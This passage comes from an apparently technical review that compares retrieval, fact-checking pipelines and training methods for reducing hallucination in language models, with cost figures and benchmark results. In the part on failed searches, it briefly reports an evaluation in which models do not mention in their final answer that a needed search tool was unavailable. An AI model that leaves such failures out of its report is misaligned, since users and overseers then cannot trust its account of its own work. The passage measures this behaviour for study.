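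Cost is a stronger objection. FINCH-ZK with ten samples cost 40 times as much as a plain answer. With three samples it cost 16 times as much and picked the right choice slightly less often than the uncorrected model. Extended thinking cost only 1.7 times as much and gave more responses that were fully correct than either version of FINCH-ZK. But gaps of a few points on 198 questions could be due to chance, and the ranking might differ for biographies because these questions test reasoning as well as recall.

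Checking against documents can be much cheaper. The whole cardiology project cost $51.82, or less than 3 cents for each of its 1,920 final answers, although the four search setups shared their first drafts. But a single run caught only 36–41% of the true hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71–80%. A developer who wants to catch most of them would have to pay for several runs.

FenCE checks claims only while building its training data, which takes about 140,000 critic calls. A checker that judged all 35 or so claims in each of Llama 3 8B's biographies at answer time would make that many calls after 4,000 answers. A product with heavy traffic would therefore need fewer critic calls with training, if training removes enough of the errors.

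### Retrieval and training on the same prompts

Retrieval did better than training in both of the experiments described earlier that allow a direct comparison. In FLAME's pilot study, retrieval raised Llama 2 7B's FActScore on biographies by 16.3 points without any training, while the best training run raised it by 2.5.

In EVER's experiments, the same model gained 16 points from DPO on corrected responses and about 40 from checking its sentences against search results as it wrote. The real gap is probably wider, because the DPO model was trained and tested on the same people.

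Neither experiment used a training recipe as strong as FenCE's, which brought Llama 2 7B to 55.4%, the same score that retrieval reached in FLAME's pilot. FenCE and FLAME used different test names and evidence, and FenCE started from the chat version of the model, so the matching scores show only that a good training recipe might compete with a simple retrieval system.

FLAME's pilot combined training with retrieval in a way that reduced accuracy. The model first wrote biographies using retrieved text, and training it to write those biographies from memory made it less accurate than no training.

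Training can help a model that still has its documents when it answers, as VERI-DPO did for hospital summaries. Xie and colleagues expect that developers could combine FenCE with answer-time methods, but they didn't test the combination.

### Frontier models with and without search

With web search, a language model can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions, for GPT-5-thinking with web search. That is close to the highest score one could expect, because about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong.

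Biographies like those used to test FenCE are no longer hard for large models either. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives GPT-5-thinking an error rate of 3.7% on FActScore prompts. With search, the rate was 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5-thinking did worse in everyday use, even with search. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error.

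Fan and colleagues built a benchmark that is difficult even for models that can use search. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but those questions must have answers that don't change. In coding, a response fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

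The table shows hallucination rates for the two models tested both ways. Both have since had successors.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
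| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on coding. Their rates rose by 2.1 and 3.3 points, but these increases are only a little larger than one standard error, so they don't show that search did harm. More thinking did help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where its rate was 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting without search.

The rates without search probably make the models look less knowledgeable than they are, because a model that states a true fact from memory but attaches the wrong citation fails the test, and citing exact sources from memory is hard. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

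Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages that it could read in full. A model that has seen only a title and a summary has to fill in the details from memory, as it would without search.

Retrieval can also fail on questions about recent news. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test in which models with web search answered daily questions based on BBC reports in six languages. A search can fail because the question contains a wrong name, the page it returns lacks the needed fact, or the model reads the page's language poorly. Search tools also helped models on Google's FACTS benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*,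 which advises some skepticism because Google's own model topped the leaderboard. FACTS uses different questions for recall and for search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search on a given prompt.

For recall, the most current figures come from AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and an October 2026 revision removed the questions that had become too easy. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

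$$H = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, as its definition implies, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so when they lacked the full answer, they almost always declined or answered only in part.

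A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, and it is a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the model has the least time to check its answers.

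### Why a model with search still needs to know what it knows

A model can't practically look up every statement it writes. The Llama 3 8B model trained with FenCE writes about 31 claims per biography, and a separate search for each would make a short answer slow and expensive. The model has to choose which claims to check, so how much search helps depends on how well the model recognizes what it doesn't know.

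Suppose a biography contains 24 claims that the model knows well, each 98% likely to be true, and six guesses, each 40% likely to be true. Without search, it contains about 4.1 errors on average. Suppose the model is then limited to six searches, and each claim it looks up becomes 98% likely to be true. If it looks up the six guesses, the average falls to 0.6 errors. If it looks up six claims at random, the average falls only to 3.4.

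Fan and colleagues asked current models short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models declined more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real. The researchers think this is because an invented title matches nothing in the training data, whereas an obscure one appears there just enough to prompt a guess. FenCE is designed to keep lesser-known facts about real items out of its training data, and these are also the facts for which a search would be most useful.

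Confidence is only a rough guide to when a search is needed. Even EAVer, the critic that searches only when it is unsure, got 15% of its high-confidence verdicts wrong.

A model also has to detect when a search has failed. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a task that needs search while the search tool is unavailable, then counting how often its final message doesn't mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI.

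Training on fact-checked responses could help with this, since FenCE's generator learned to write less about obscure people and more about famous ones. But it learned to omit claims or decline to answer, which is the wrong response when a search tool is available. A developer who plans to deploy the model with search could use the same verdicts to teach it when to search. Where the generator answers "unknown" about a false claim, the developer could replace the claim with a search query in the training target instead of deleting it.
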